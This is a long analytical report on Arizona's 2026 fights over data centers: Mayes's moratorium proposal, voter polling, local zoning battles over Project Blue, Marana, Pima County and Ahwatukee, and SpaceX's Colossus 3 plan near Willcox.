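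A data center with its own power plant would answer much of Mayes's complaint about bills, since other customers would have little to pay for. In Arizona, however, Project Blue and the data centers that APS serves rely on a utility. Glendale's Project Eagle plans its own plant, but Mayes said that power plants in or near residential neighborhoods were among the things that most angered residents. Trump's solution can therefore ease the problem with bills while increasing opposition from neighbors.

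A data center can make lower taxes possible if it pays a lot of tax and needs few public services. In Arizona, the outcome depends on the sales tax exemption, which prevents a town from collecting sales tax on the most expensive equipment in a certified data center.

Other Republicans had stopped following Trump on this issue. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said on August 20 that "we need to take a pause, probably" (Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium* (2026)). Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze approvals of new data centers until the state could audit them, according to Semafor's *Britt: Congress should turn Trump’s data center pledge into law*. If that is right, Texas joined New York in having some kind of statewide halt.

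Alabama Senator Katie Britt took a position between theirs and Trump's. She told Semafor that the country needed neither a national moratorium nor "a data center on every corner". Coolidge had used almost the same phrase the day after Mayes's announcement. Britt wanted Congress to turn the White House's voluntary pledge on electricity costs into law. That would do more for Arizona's electricity customers than the pledge does now, because companies could no longer avoid its terms by declining to sign.

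### What Arizona voters told a pollster

Coolidge admitted that data centers were "not polling well". The best evidence for Arizona is Noble Predictive Insights' *Arizona Voters Want the Brakes Put on New Data Centers* (2026), a survey of 1,040 registered voters conducted from August 10 to 13, before the Colorado River cut and more than two weeks before Mayes's announcement.

Fifty-seven percent of voters opposed building additional large data centers in Arizona, 30 percent supported it and 13 percent were unsure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 35 percent of voters strongly opposed and 9 percent strongly in favor. In a second question, voters had to choose between limiting development because of water use, electricity demand and infrastructure costs, and encouraging it because of possible investment and tax revenue.

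| Registered voters | Support more large data centers | Oppose them | Encourage development | Limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 57% | 18% | 61% |
| Republicans | 42% | 46% | 27% | 54% |
| "Trump-first" Republicans | 49% | 37% | 32% | 51% |

On the second question, the share of skeptics rose only from 57 to 61 percent. Support fell much further, from 30 to 18 percent, and the share that chose neither side rose from 13 to 21 percent. Apparently, more supporters became unsure than switched sides when they read about water and power. The wording probably contributed, because it listed three specific drawbacks but only two rather abstract benefits, and didn't mention jobs.

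A plurality of Trump-first Republicans, the people most likely to agree with his post, supported more data centers on the first question, but a majority of them chose limits on the second. Seventy-one percent of Democrats and 61 percent of independents also chose limits.

Neither question was about a moratorium. A voter who wanted to "limit" data centers might have been happy with Hobbs's water fee, a strict zoning rule in Chandler or a complete halt. The 61 percent is therefore good evidence that Arizonans wanted the state to act, but it doesn't show that they wanted the moratorium Mayes proposed.

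The precision of the numbers is also in some doubt. Noble gave a margin of error of 3.04 points for the full sample, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and Noble recruited people from an opt-in online panel, where volunteers sign up to take surveys. Weighting the answers to match the electorate can only partly correct for this. A lead of 43 points is large enough to be reliable anyway, but a gap of 4 points among Republicans is not.

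Voters trusted Hobbs over Biggs to manage data center growth by 39 percent to 30. Another 11 percent trusted them equally, 13 percent trusted neither and 8 percent were unsure. The poll was taken before Hobbs refused to back a moratorium, so it doesn't show whether her refusal lost her some of those voters or reassured others.

Rural voters were slightly more likely than city voters to support limits, at 64 percent to 59 percent. The rural figure may indicate opinion in places such as Yuma County, in the state's southwestern corner. *Reaction to Arizona attorney general's call for statewide pause* (Vargas, 2026) reported on September 1 that people across the county were reacting to Mayes's proposal, but the written story for the local station KYMA quoted none of them.

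### The charge that Mayes acted for votes

Coolidge told the Arizona Capitol Times that it was "political season" and that calling for a moratorium was "politically expedient." She did not think Mayes's proposal would become law. She expected serious policy to come after the election, from somewhere between what she called "build everything" and "build nothing" hysteria.

The timing supports the objection that the election influenced Mayes's call for a moratorium. She announced it nine weeks before the election and five days after Noble published its poll. The legislature could not act until January, so she could have waited until mid-November without delaying a bill. In the same press release, the Arizona Attorney General's Office announced a town hall about a planned hyperscale data center in Ahwatukee, part of Phoenix, to be held on October 14, less than three weeks before election day.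 Mayes also had reason to care about small numbers of voters, having won her first term in 2022 by 280 votes, according to Axios' *Kris Mayes' legal approach under spotlight in 2026 Arizona AG race* (2025).

The Interior Department's August 21 cut to Arizona's river water is another plausible reason for the date. Mayes had also been fighting Project Blue's power contract since around the turn of the year, well before the campaign season, which shows that her interest in the subject was real. But that fight doesn't explain why she went from challenging one contract to calling for a halt to approvals across the state, or why she did so at the end of August.

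A moratorium was also not certain to win votes. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that a Wisconsin candidate for governor who built her campaign around a one-year moratorium narrowly lost the Democratic primary to David Crowley, who wanted local communities to have a veto. In Arizona, the Democrats running for governor and for the Commission had access to the same poll as Mayes, but none of them called for a halt. They may have judged that promising strict rules would win most of the same voters and lose fewer of the others.

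The election probably influenced when Mayes spoke and how dramatically she put it. It is less likely to explain her position, because she still held it a month after winning. On December 3, she told the town hall in Cochise that she would support a moratorium bill, De Leon reported.

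## The Tucson argument that the fight is about local control

On September 12, 2026, twelve days after Mayes called for a moratorium, Tucson's Arizona Daily Star published Tim Steller's column *Data center opposition is about gaining some control*. Steller argued that Mayes, who had met with pushback, was just voicing people's wish for some control.

Local control can mean a town council's power to refuse a data center, or residents' power to hear about a project in time to object and to overturn a council decision they dislike. If the opposition is mostly about control, it should be fiercest where officials decided in secret or had no power to say no, and a fair hearing should win over at least some opponents. A hearing should change few minds if the opposition is mostly about water and electricity bills.

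### Project Blue's unnamed customer

On June 17, 2025, the Pima County Board of Supervisors voted 3 to 2 to rezone 290 acres of county land southeast of Tucson for Project Blue and to sell it for nearly $21 million. Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) described a "technology campus" of up to 2.25 million square feet. The public knew that Beale Infrastructure was the developer, but the Arizona Daily Star reported that the operator "will be announced in the future".

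In August, the Tucson City Council unanimously opposed annexing the site and rejected a development agreement, according to Axios' *Marana data center campaign could be sign of things to come*. The project went ahead on county land anyway.

Opponents turned back to the county, and about 70 of them came to the supervisors' meeting on September 2. In response to the protests, the board voted that day to change its policies for future projects on environmental reviews and on nondisclosure agreements, in which officials promise to keep a company's plans confidential, but it did not change its decision on this project. Supervisor Rex Scott, who had voted for the land sale, said the opposition "didn't cause me to reconsider my decision to support the project", though it had taught him more about people's concerns (Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County votes to change two policies* (2025)).

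In December, the supervisors similarly turned down a health review for lack of time. The county's Board of Health had unanimously recommended that the supervisors apply an ordinance for heavy users of water and power before any final decision, according to Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County rejects health review as Project Blue land sale nears closing* (2025). The supervisors also approved a binding agreement with Beale by another 3 to 2 vote. It included $15 million in community investments, and union members spoke in favor of it, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Opponents still complained about the secret end user, water and public health (Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*).

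In January 2026 the No Desert Data Center Coalition, the main local opposition group, sued the county over the land sale and rezoning. It alleged that officials had hidden the project's purpose behind a "bodyguard of lies", including phony "potential" plans for the land. Coalition member Reed Spurling told Deseret News that democracy requires open meetings and public disclosure, and that the county "didn't give us that opportunity".

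The timing of the lawsuit is good evidence for Steller's reading. Beale had already switched to air cooling, which removed most of the objection to the site's own water use, yet opponents continued with a case about deception. But air cooling needs more electricity, which gave opponents a new practical complaint, and residents had been concerned about water and energy from early on. In *My Statement Regarding Today's Vote*, a county supervisor wrote that the vast majority of residents who contacted the office wanted a no vote. Most of them raised energy and water, often because of what they had seen data centers do elsewhere.

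### Chandler had the power to refuse

Chandler's city council always had control over the decision, and on December 11, 2025, it unanimously rejected the $2.5 billion project that Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for. Sinema had warned at a city planning meeting that the federal government would soon override local zoning. "When federal preemption comes, we'll no longer have that privilege," she said, according to Deseret News. She was also appealing to local control, by urging Chandler to approve the project on its own terms while it still could.

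Plautz (2025), in *Arizona City Rejects Data Center After AI Lobbying Push*, described the vote as the end of a "fight over local control". Vice Mayor Christine Ellis gave a more practical reason for voting no. She had judged the project by its local benefits rather than by the national push to build AI, and recalled asking Sinema, "what's in it for Chandler?" A better offer might have changed her vote, which suggests that local control was not the only issue.

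The federal takeover that Sinema predicted had not happened a year later. The presidential order of December 2025 spares state data center rules, but that protection does not cover the whole order. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found no data center exemption in the part that tells federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws".

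### Marana's failed referendum

On January 6, 2026, Marana's council unanimously approved a Beale campus that is not part of Project Blue. On February 4, Arizonans for Responsible Development, a committee sponsored by the labor group Worker Power, submitted two petitions, one for each parcel, to put the decision to a public vote. Each petition had about 2,800 signatures and needed about 1,400 valid ones.

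Asking for a vote fits the idea that people wanted control, but the No Desert Data Center Coalition, which worked on the campaign, saw the referendum mainly as a way to stop the project. In a statement quoted by the Copper Courier (2026), the coalition said that elected officials had "failed to protect us" and that it would not allow Beale to build "harmful hyperscale data centers in our communities".

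The town clerk ruled the petitions invalid because they left out the properties' legal descriptions, the formal wording that identifies a piece of land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Tucson Spotlight's *Marana data center fight heads to court* reported that the sponsor, Arizonans for Responsible Development, had asked to withdraw the petitions on February 17, the day before the town announced the result, because it "no longer supports placing these measures on the ballot". Worker Power did not publicly explain the reversal, and the clerk refused the withdrawal request.

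Residents sued the town over the rejected petitions, according to Arizona Luminaria. The outcome is unclear. HB 2873, which Hobbs later vetoed, would have allowed the kind of withdrawal the sponsor attempted. Natali Fierros of Rural Arizona Action said her organization had assumed Hobbs would sign it.

Opponents elsewhere may find a referendum even harder. Marana is small, so the campaign needed few signatures, and Worker Power had experience collecting them. Residents also need an official decision to challenge, such as a rezoning. Axios noted that many data centers go on land already zoned for industrial use, where there may be no such decision.

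In October 2026, Marana's council adopted stricter noise limits and new requirements for dismantling data centers that go offline (Cree, 2026, *Marana tightens data center rules*). A landowner, TMR Investors, then brought a $350 million claim against the town, arguing that its data center regulations had lowered the value of land in the Tortolita area. TMR offered to drop the claim if the town let it skip rezoning (Cree, 2026, *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception*).

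On December 1 the council split 3 to 3 on that deal, which would also let TMR skip the public hearings that the town's rules require. It postponed the decision until December 15, according to De Leon (2026), in *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning*. If the deal passes, there would be no rezoning vote for residents to try to overturn.

### A data center campus that may need no vote

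A developer in Pima County may not need a waiver to avoid a public vote. Project Gravel is a proposal for eight data center buildings, totaling about 1.6 million square feet, on 160 acres just outside Sahuarita, south of Tucson. County staff had been quietly evaluating it for months when a public records request by the Tucson Agenda revealed the details described in *What is Project Gravel?* (Ferguson, 2026).

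In 1969 a company that wanted to build a chemical plant there asked the county to rezone hundreds of acres for industry. The company appears to have completed the requirements for only about 10 of them, and the rest went back to rural zoning. The current developer, an Idaho company called Sahuarita Holdings, wants to finish meeting the 1969 conditions. County staff could then approve the data centers without a vote by the elected supervisors. Unlike Project Blue, the plan involves no county land, so the supervisors wouldn't vote on a land sale either.

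They might still vote on an electric substation that the campus needs, but Ferguson could not determine whether they are allowed to reject one that meets the county's minimum criteria. The Regional Flood Control District turned down the drainage plan, though the company can submit another.

The county's procurement department had signed a nondisclosure agreement for this project too, in 2025. The documents Ferguson reviewed did not include figures for how much water or electricity the campus would use. Residents therefore had little information about the project and perhaps no vote on it. Supervisor Jennifer Allen, who represents the area, said she would be the first to vote no if the project came before the board.

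### Whether better consultation would be enough

According to Arizona Capitol Times, the governor's resiliency office found that communities were "overwhelmed" by the number and size of proposals, and that there was "a disconnect between state-level energy policymaking" and what those communities face. These findings support the argument for local control, but they also suggest that communities lack staff and expertise. A town with full legal authority over a project may still lack the engineers to check a developer's forecast of how much power it will use.

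Liu (2026) went further in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, arguing that underfunded local governments are no match for data center developers. The title is too strong for Arizona, because Chandler refused a project backed by national lobbyists. The argument better fits Pima County, where officials said they could not complete a health review before a developer's deadline.

If Cynthia Zwick is right that the backlash is about "just a simple lack of communication", opposition should soften when officials explain a project early and honestly. Her state office represents household utility customers, yet she didn't name bills as the main cause.

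Tucson's own consultation gives some reason to doubt this. In early 2026 the city held public meetings and ran a survey on what rules to set for large data centers, and some opponents responded that it shouldn't allow any. The No Desert Data Center Coalition's *There is Time to Fix Pima County's Proposed Zoning Ordinance* appears on a website with the slogan "Not. One. Drop." A February message to supporters on the same site said the city's process should end with no large data centers at all. Melinda Matson Spina, a supporter of the group, wrote in the Arizona Daily Star while the survey was open that standards would "never be enough" and that data centers do not belong in deserts.

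Committed activists are not typical residents, but polls also show that people have practical objections. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* lists the most common worries as environmental effects, costs and having a data center nearby. Brookings also rejected the claim that foreign propaganda is behind the opposition, a theory that Ferguson said Sinema was promoting. These findings don't show how many people would accept a data center after a fair process.

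Control and resources are hard to separate because people usually want a say over something that could harm them. Secrecy probably made the Project Blue fight angrier and longer, and it explains why residents demanded new disclosure policies. But concerns about water, bills and noise better explain why so many of them opposed data centers in the first place. Legislation that gave residents notice and hearings but did nothing about costs or water would likely disappoint many of the people Mayes hoped to represent.

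### The rules Tucson and Pima County wrote

The rules local governments adopted deal with both kinds of complaint. Tucson's August 2026 zoning ordinance controls where large data centers can go and sets requirements for their design, noise, backup power and water use, Schmidt reported. It also requires environmental review and public notice.

Pima County wanted to align its code with the city's. In mid-August its supervisors voted 3 to 2 to have staff draft a 120-day moratorium to give the county time to finish its zoning rules. They also voted 4 to 1 to revise the disclosure policies they had written after Project Blue, according to Arizona Luminaria. Allen had revisited those policies after seeing developers rush to apply for the state tax break in June. She wanted the county to study the environmental effects of every large user of water and energy, however the project came before the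 county.

The board passed the revised policies in September, but the policies cannot undo secrecy that the county has already promised (Cree, 2026, *Pima County to revise data center rules*). Allen had asked staff to find out whether companies with older nondisclosure agreements would follow the new policy, but she acknowledged that doing so was "clearly optional".

On September 22 the supervisors approved the moratorium itself, 3 to 2. It exempts Project Blue and Project Gravel, the only two data centers the county said it was discussing with developers. Ferguson (2026), in *A moratorium for no one*, pointed out that a new project would need several months to get its permit anyway, so a 120-day wait might have little effect on a developer.

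The board added the exemption after an unplanned closed session that lasted about an hour. Ferguson guessed that someone had threatened legal action, but officials would not confirm it. Scott said he supported the exemption and then voted against the moratorium because of advice from the county attorney's office. Allen defended the pause as time to write a zoning code that leads to "good, informed decisions". The pause could still be worthwhile if the code is strong and is ready before the next application.

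As of early December, the county had not adopted the code. The draft includes requirements for cooling systems, noise and setbacks (Cree, in *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules*). The supervisors plan to vote on it December 8. If the 120 days began with the September vote, the moratorium ends around January 20, 2027, which leaves about six weeks for changes.

One proposal would keep data centers at least 200 feet from residential parcels. The Arizona State University heat study detected warming up to about 1,760 feet from a site. The setback would spare neighbors the strongest effects, but many homes beyond it could still be slightly warmer.

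The No Desert Data Center Coalition would prefer a total ban but called the draft a small step in the right direction. It wants setbacks at least as large as Tucson's, independent monitoring paid for by the operator, and offsets for all the water a data center consumes. It also wants the county to be able to revoke permits and to scale fines to the owner's wealth, so that a rich company cannot treat them as a cost of doing business.

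### When local control is an argument against a halt

Steller defended Mayes's request as an expression of people's wish for control, but a statewide moratorium would take control away from towns like Buckeye that want data centers. Sine Kerr, Andy Biggs's running mate, had cited local choice in rejecting a moratorium.

Local governments have also shown that they can refuse projects without the state's help. Graziano (2026) reported in *Arizona county rejects proposed La Osa data center* that supervisors in Pinal County, between Phoenix and Tucson, voted 4 to 1 in August 2026 against rezoning land for the project. Mayes called for her moratorium days after that report.

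Opponents also face a longer-term risk, because a legislature that can stop every town from approving a data center can also take away their power to refuse one. West Virginia has already barred counties and cities from limiting data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review. Arizona's Republicans tried to restrict local zoning over small nuclear reactors in 2025, and a future majority could do the same for data centers. A halt with a fixed end date would be a milder use of state power than West Virginia's law, but it would still move the decision from the town to the state.

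Kerr would leave the decision to the towns, but not everyone who opposes restrictions values local control. In a June guest commentary for Arizona Capitol Times, Andrew Gould (2026) complained of officials who think that "opposition is the same thing as oversight". He thinks some towns are deciding badly, and he argued that the United States could fall behind China if it regulated and delayed data centers.

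The best reply on Mayes's side is that a town's decision to approve a data center also affects people outside the town. Tucson refused Project Blue, but the project will get its power from Tucson Electric Power, which also serves the city's residents. If the project's power contract doesn't cover its costs, those residents could pay for a data center that their own council rejected. Water supplies cross town boundaries too, and a city that approves a project that uses a lot of water may buy that water from a rural area that had no vote.

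Developers can also respond to local resistance by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes companies doing this and gives the example of a project that met pushback in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. A statewide rule would prevent such moves within Arizona, but a developer could still go to Nevada or New Mexico, which is why the institute wants a national moratorium.

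This reply justifies overruling a town for some harms more than others. Noise and heat mostly affect people near a site, so a town can weigh them well enough itself, unless the site is on its border. Electricity costs and regional water shortages are better reasons for state action, but the state could address them by setting requirements for every data center while still letting Buckeye approve projects and Chandler refuse them. A moratorium is easiest to defend while those requirements don't exist. Resident votes, which Mayes suggested later, would give people in the host town more control, but the utility's customers in the next town would still have no say.

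## From campaign promise to draft bill (October to December 2026)

Mayes held two town halls about data centers in the fall of 2026, one on October 14 about a campus in Phoenix and one on December 3 about SpaceX's plans in Cochise County. Between the two, Democrats won control of state government, which gave her moratorium a realistic chance of becoming law.

### Menlo Digital's campus in Ahwatukee

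The October town hall was about a campus that the developer Menlo Digital is building in Phoenix's Ahwatukee area. The Attorney General's Office had said Mayes would hold the meeting in Ahwatukee, but it took place in Mesa. Dozens of Phoenix-area residents came to tell her their concerns (Beck, 2026, *'A very serious health concern'*).

Menlo plans five buildings with a million square feet on 38 acres, plus an electric substation. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Ahwatukee residents push back on proposed 38-acre Menlo Digital data center* (2026), the company says the campus could draw more than 257 MW, including 180 MW for the computers. Cooling would presumably use most of the rest.

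The power will come from Salt River Project, which told FOX 10 Phoenix that the developer would pay the full upfront cost of the infrastructure and that other customers' rates would not rise because of it. The promise about rates is harder to check than the payment, because it also depends on how the utility divides the cost of its power plants among its customers. Mayes has less leverage here than she had over Project Blue, because there is no Corporation Commission approval for her to appeal.

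Ana Marshall, whose house backs onto the site, asked whether anyone would like to buy a home 150 feet from a data center. She expected noise and air pollution. Craig Evans, who chairs the Ahwatukee Community Alliance, said light and noise from the site were already waking children at 3:30 a.m. His group opposes a data center of this size beside homes, but not data centers in general.

Heat is a reasonable concern too. Menlo says it uses air cooling, and the campus could draw about 50% more power than the largest one in the Arizona State University heat study. Marshall's house is well within the distance at which that study detected warming.

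Residents had little chance to object because the project needed no rezoning. The land has had commerce-park zoning since 1996, which allows offices and light industry, and Phoenix used to treat data centers as similar to offices. The city has since tightened its rules, but the new rules don't apply to Menlo, which received preliminary approvals in 2024, according to ABC15's *Ahwatukee neighbors calling for stronger regulations on data center under construction* (2026). The city told ABC15 that it could not answer residents' concerns definitively until the data center was built and running, when it could check the site against city code.

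Menlo said on its website in August that it was halfway through permitting. It expected to finish the substation by the end of the year and the data hall in early 2027. A halt on new approvals would therefore come too late for much of the project. Boan reported that Mayes still named the project in November as one she would like to pause.

In November the Ahwatukee Community Alliance, a neighborhood group, filed an $11 million notice of claim against Phoenix, the step Arizona law requires before a lawsuit seeking damages from a city. The group wants compensation for noise and lost property value, and it alleges that Phoenix fast-tracked data center permits through "backroom deals" (Webb, 2026, *Homeowners accuse Phoenix of "backroom deals" in $11 million data center claim*). Members met on November 22 to plan their next steps (Schoenheider, 2026, *Neighborhood group prepares to sue City of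 Phoenix over data center*). In Marana, by contrast, a landowner is demanding $350 million on the grounds that the town's data center rules are too strict.

### Did data centers decide the election?

On November 3, Mayes defeated Warren Petersen, the Republican president of the state Senate. Hobbs won a second term and Democrats took both houses of the legislature, giving the party its first trifecta in 60 years. Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill won the two Corporation Commission seats up for election, unseating Kevin Thompson.

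Priest (2026) writes in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona's new Democratic trifecta* that a backlash against data centers "helped propel" the Democrats to these victories. This is plausible, since 57 percent of voters opposed more large data centers in August, and more of them trusted Hobbs than Andy Biggs to manage the industry's growth. Senate President-elect Priya Sundareshan also told Boan that Democrats had been hearing a lot from voters on the subject.

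But Hobbs and Biggs both wanted to end the tax break and both rejected a moratorium, so the issue gave voters little reason to choose between them for governor. The president's party also tends to lose ground in midterm elections, so Arizona Democrats could have expected some gains under a Republican president anyway.

The Commission races are a better place to look for an effect, because commissioners approve power contracts and decide who pays for new plants. But the effect of data centers is hard to separate from that of electricity bills in general. APS and Tucson Electric Power were both seeking rate increases at the time, which could have angered voters who weren't thinking about data centers.

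The data center issue probably won the Democrats some votes, most likely in the Commission races, but there is no good evidence that it decided any contest. A survey of voters' reasons for their choices would help settle this, as would a comparison of how the vote shifted near proposed sites and in similar places without one. The attorney general's race does show that a candidate could call for a moratorium and still win statewide.

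Pratte and Hill will hold two of the Commission's five seats, so they will need a third vote to block anything. They may sometimes get it from Rachel Walden, who voted against Project Blue's power contract in 2025. If a similar contract came up in 2027, the three could reject it.

### What the winning Democrats want

The people quoted in Boan's article wanted different things, though its headline described Arizona Democrats as calling for a moratorium. Mayes wanted no new data centers until the state knew "whether we have the power to service these things." In August she had set a broader condition, that the pause last until Arizona had a plan for the industry's growth. Utilities could answer the power question with a forecast, but a growth plan would also have to cover water, heat and where to build.

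Sundareshan was sympathetic but did not commit herself. She said that a moratorium, lasting until lawmakers worked out requirements for water and energy use, "may well be one way to go". She gave the Commerce Authority's last-minute approvals of tax breaks as a reason to act quickly. (Mayes put the number of approvals at 107.)

Hobbs's communications director, Christian Slater, said the Democrats would try to make the tax-break pause permanent. He also promised "guardrails" to keep data centers from raising other Arizonans' energy costs or pumping water unchecked, and said the governor would listen to communities worried about data centers nearby. The state could do all of this and still approve new data centers.

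As of early December, Hobbs does not appear to have said whether she would sign a moratorium. Her clearest statement is still the one from September, when she said a moratorium was not the answer. At the December town hall, Mayes said only that she hoped the governor would sign a bill if one passed, De Leon reported. If Hobbs vetoed it, lawmakers would need two-thirds of both houses to override her.

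Mayes's moratorium would need only a simple majority in each house and the governor's signature, while Hobbs's proposal to end the tax break permanently would probably need a two-thirds vote. Democrats could therefore pass the moratorium, which they disagree about, without Republican votes, but would probably need some to end the tax break, which they agree on. They have until the tax-break pause runs out in 2029 to find those votes.

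In *How data centers could test Arizona Democrats' unity*, Beck (2026), like Priest, treated the issue as one that could divide the party. One compromise would be a short pause that ended once Hobbs's guardrails were in force. Mayes would get a halt, and Hobbs could then reopen the state to projects that met the new terms.

John Kavanagh, who will lead the Senate's Republican minority in 2027, thought the Democrats' efforts would probably make no difference. He told Boan that the "governor's ordered moratorium", meaning the tax-break pause, was so badly worded that more than 100 data centers were already in the pipeline. Better wording might have prevented the June rush for tax breaks, but the pause was never meant to stop construction. The pipeline is still a serious problem for Mayes, because a halt that spares every project already under way would not stop much of the expected growth.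 Kavanagh also called a moratorium a mistake in itself, saying the country needs data centers for defense and computing.

### The size of Colossus 3

The largest project in the dispute is Colossus 3, a data center of up to nine buildings that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, wants to build near Willcox, about 80 miles east of Tucson. The first two Colossus data centers are in Tennessee. The third would cost $50 billion and draw 6,000 MW when complete, according to Focal News' *Arizona AG Kris Mayes Says Nuisance Law Could Challenge SpaceX's $50 Billion* (2026), which is based largely on interviews with the radio station KTAR.

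| | Menlo Digital | Project Blue | Colossus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Ahwatukee, Phoenix | Near Tucson | Near Willcox |
| Land | 38 acres | 290 acres | About 750 acres |
| Power | 257 MW | 286 MW by 2028 | 6,000 MW when complete |
| Supplier | Salt River Project | Tucson Electric Power | Two electric cooperatives |
| Status in early December 2026 | Under construction | Power contract approved but under appeal | County vote due December 9 |

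Six thousand megawatts is about three times the capacity of all the data centers the Commission counted statewide in April. Mayes said it was close to 20 percent of Arizona's current generating capacity, according to *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk* (Davis, 2026). The data center's share of the electricity Arizona generates would be larger, because many power plants sit idle for much of the year while a data center runs day and night.

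Frank Antenori, who chairs the Cochise County Board of Supervisors, called her figure overblown. He told KTAR that SpaceX was not going to "flip the switch" in six months and put six gigawatts on the grid. That argument concerns when the demand would arrive and doesn't change the total. A gradual build gives utilities time to add plants, but the county might approve the whole campus years before anyone knows where the last few gigawatts will come from.

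### Where the power would come from

SpaceX told De Leon that the site would have "no gas turbines and no on-site power plant". The site would take power from the grid through the Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative and the Arizona Electric Power Cooperative. An electric cooperative belongs to the customers it serves, so it has no outside shareholders to absorb a loss.

That makes the terms of the power contract even more important than they were for Project Blue. In the earlier simplified electricity bill example, 500,000 households each paid $200 a year after a 300 MW data center left. Colossus 3 would need 20 times as much power, and a rural cooperative has far fewer households to share the cost of an unused plant. Other companies might build the plants and take on some of the risk, but the cooperatives' members would need to see that in the contract.

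Each building would have about 10 MW of natural-gas generators, which SpaceX said it would run only for tests and during outages. Nine buildings would have about 90 MW, or 1.5 percent of the campus's full demand. That could presumably power safety equipment and a few other systems during an outage, but nearly all the computers would have to shut down. This is better for air quality than installing enough diesel generators to keep working, as many data centers do. It also means the company would depend almost completely on a grid that doesn't yet have the power plants to serve it.

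Mayes doubts that SpaceX would wait for them. At the December town hall, she said the company behind Colossus 1, in Memphis, had promised to use power from the local utility but "didn't wanna wait" and installed refurbished jet engines. SpaceX told De Leon it would not do anything similar near Willcox, but Mayes said she did not believe that any of the company's promises were in an enforceable agreement. The county could make this one enforceable by issuing the permit on the condition that SpaceX not build an on-site power plant.

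### Water for the cooling system and for the power plants

The cooling system's one-time fill of 3 million to 6 million gallons is 9 to 18 acre-feet, about what 28 to 55 homes use in a year. SpaceX said it would prefer recycled wastewater from the neighboring Apache power plant. Its second choice is non-drinking water trucked in, possibly from outside the region. It is not proposing a large new well, and it told De Leon it would support "enforceable conditions" on its water promises for as long as the data center operates.

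If the dry-cooling system works as described, the data center itself would have very little effect on the area's groundwater. Residents aren't sure it will work. One said company representatives had admitted at an earlier meeting that they were still developing the technology for this project, according to Focal News' *Arizona AG Demands Binding SpaceX Promises* (2026). An enforceable limit on water use would protect neighbors by making SpaceX bear the risk of the technology failing.

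The power plants could use far more water than the site itself. If steam plants with cooling towers supplied all 6,000 MW around the clock, they would consume about 90,000 acre-feet a year, based on the Water Resources Research Center's average for such plants. That is more than Ceres projected for every data center around Phoenix, power plants included. Solar panels and dry-cooled gas plants would use very little. The project's effect on water will therefore depend mostly on its power source, and the plants may be far from Willcox.

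### Cochise County's response

According to her office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Urges Cochise County to Delay Vote*, Mayes wrote to the county's planning commission on November 19 asking it to postpone its December 9 vote on the project until state and federal regulators had reviewed it. Her questions covered the power source, groundwater protection, roads, wildlife and whether local fire crews could handle an emergency at the site.

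Residents had raised some of the same concerns at a public meeting in Sierra Vista, which Davis covered in *Southern Arizona residents blast SpaceX data center proposal*. Cree (2026) wrote in *Cochise County supervisor blasts AG Mayes over SpaceX concerns* that Antenori delivered a "sharp rebuke" of Mayes's concerns about the county's handling of the proposal. In the first days of December, the county refused to delay the vote.

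Business leaders also objected. Danny Seiden, president of the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry, told Mayes on KTAR to "sit down, enjoy the show, stay in your seat." He cited the project's investment, its 5,500 construction jobs and its roughly 1,000 permanent jobs. Mayes replied that the chamber should defend ratepayers, many of them businesses, who might have to help pay for the project's power.

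A thousand permanent jobs would matter in a rural county, but a $50 billion investment works out to $50 million a job, about nine times the figure for the data center planned in Jay, Maine. In *Elon Musk's Colossus 3 AI data center faces Cochise County vote*, Steller also listed tax revenue among the project's promised benefits. The amount will depend partly on whether the site qualifies for the sales-tax exemption.

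### The town hall on December 3

Nearly 300 people came to the elementary school gym in Cochise, according to *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center* (Mendoza, 2026). More than 40 spoke, most of them against the project. They worried about their wells, electricity demand, noise, traffic on U.S. 191 and the sandhill cranes that winter at the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed. One resident predicted that the area's farms would be dry in about five years if nobody resolved the water question. The one-time fill would not dry out the farms, but local wells are already going dry, so residents have good reason to distrust another large water user.

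Several speakers complained that the county had not written its permit rules with a project this big in mind, and that they had not had time to read the hearing documents, which the county posted on December 2, a week before the vote. Mayes had made a similar complaint about consultation in August. Other speakers wanted binding commitments on water, power and jobs, as Davis (2026) reported in *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox*.

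Supporters of the project also spoke. A Willcox man said opposing it would make him a hypocrite because he uses his phone every day, and asked why a large local dairy had not caused the same outcry. A woman said she trusted the cooperatives and the supervisors, and wondered why officials who could answer questions were not in the room. Mayes replied that anyone could attend. Another man said that state law leaves land-use decisions to counties. Mayes agreed, but said the state still enforces its other laws.

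She had also said in a radio interview that day that it was "within the county's right" to give the project an initial approval. Her staff had met with SpaceX by video two days earlier and had not gotten all the answers they wanted. She thought the company should take questions in public, as utility executives did under oath when she served on the Corporation Commission.

### What Mayes can do without a new law

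At the town hall, one resident gave Mayes a written plea for her office to step in at once, and another wanted her to ask a court to block the planning commission's vote. She did not say whether she would. Such a case would be difficult because she would have to show that the county was breaking the law, and she had just acknowledged its right to decide.

Her office has more power once a company causes harm. Nuisance law lets a court stop or limit an activity that unreasonably interferes with other people's health, comfort or use of their property. Mayes told Boan that she planned to be "very aggressive" in using it against data centers and other industrial-scale water users that harm their neighbors.

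At the town hall, she cited her office's January 2026 settlement with Riverview, the dairy near Willcox, as an example. Riverview agreed to pay to replace neighbors' wells, supply the neighbors with water in the meantime, and stop irrigating 2,000 acres of farmland over 12 years. Her office valued the settlement at $11 million when announcing it, though Mayes said $12 million in December.

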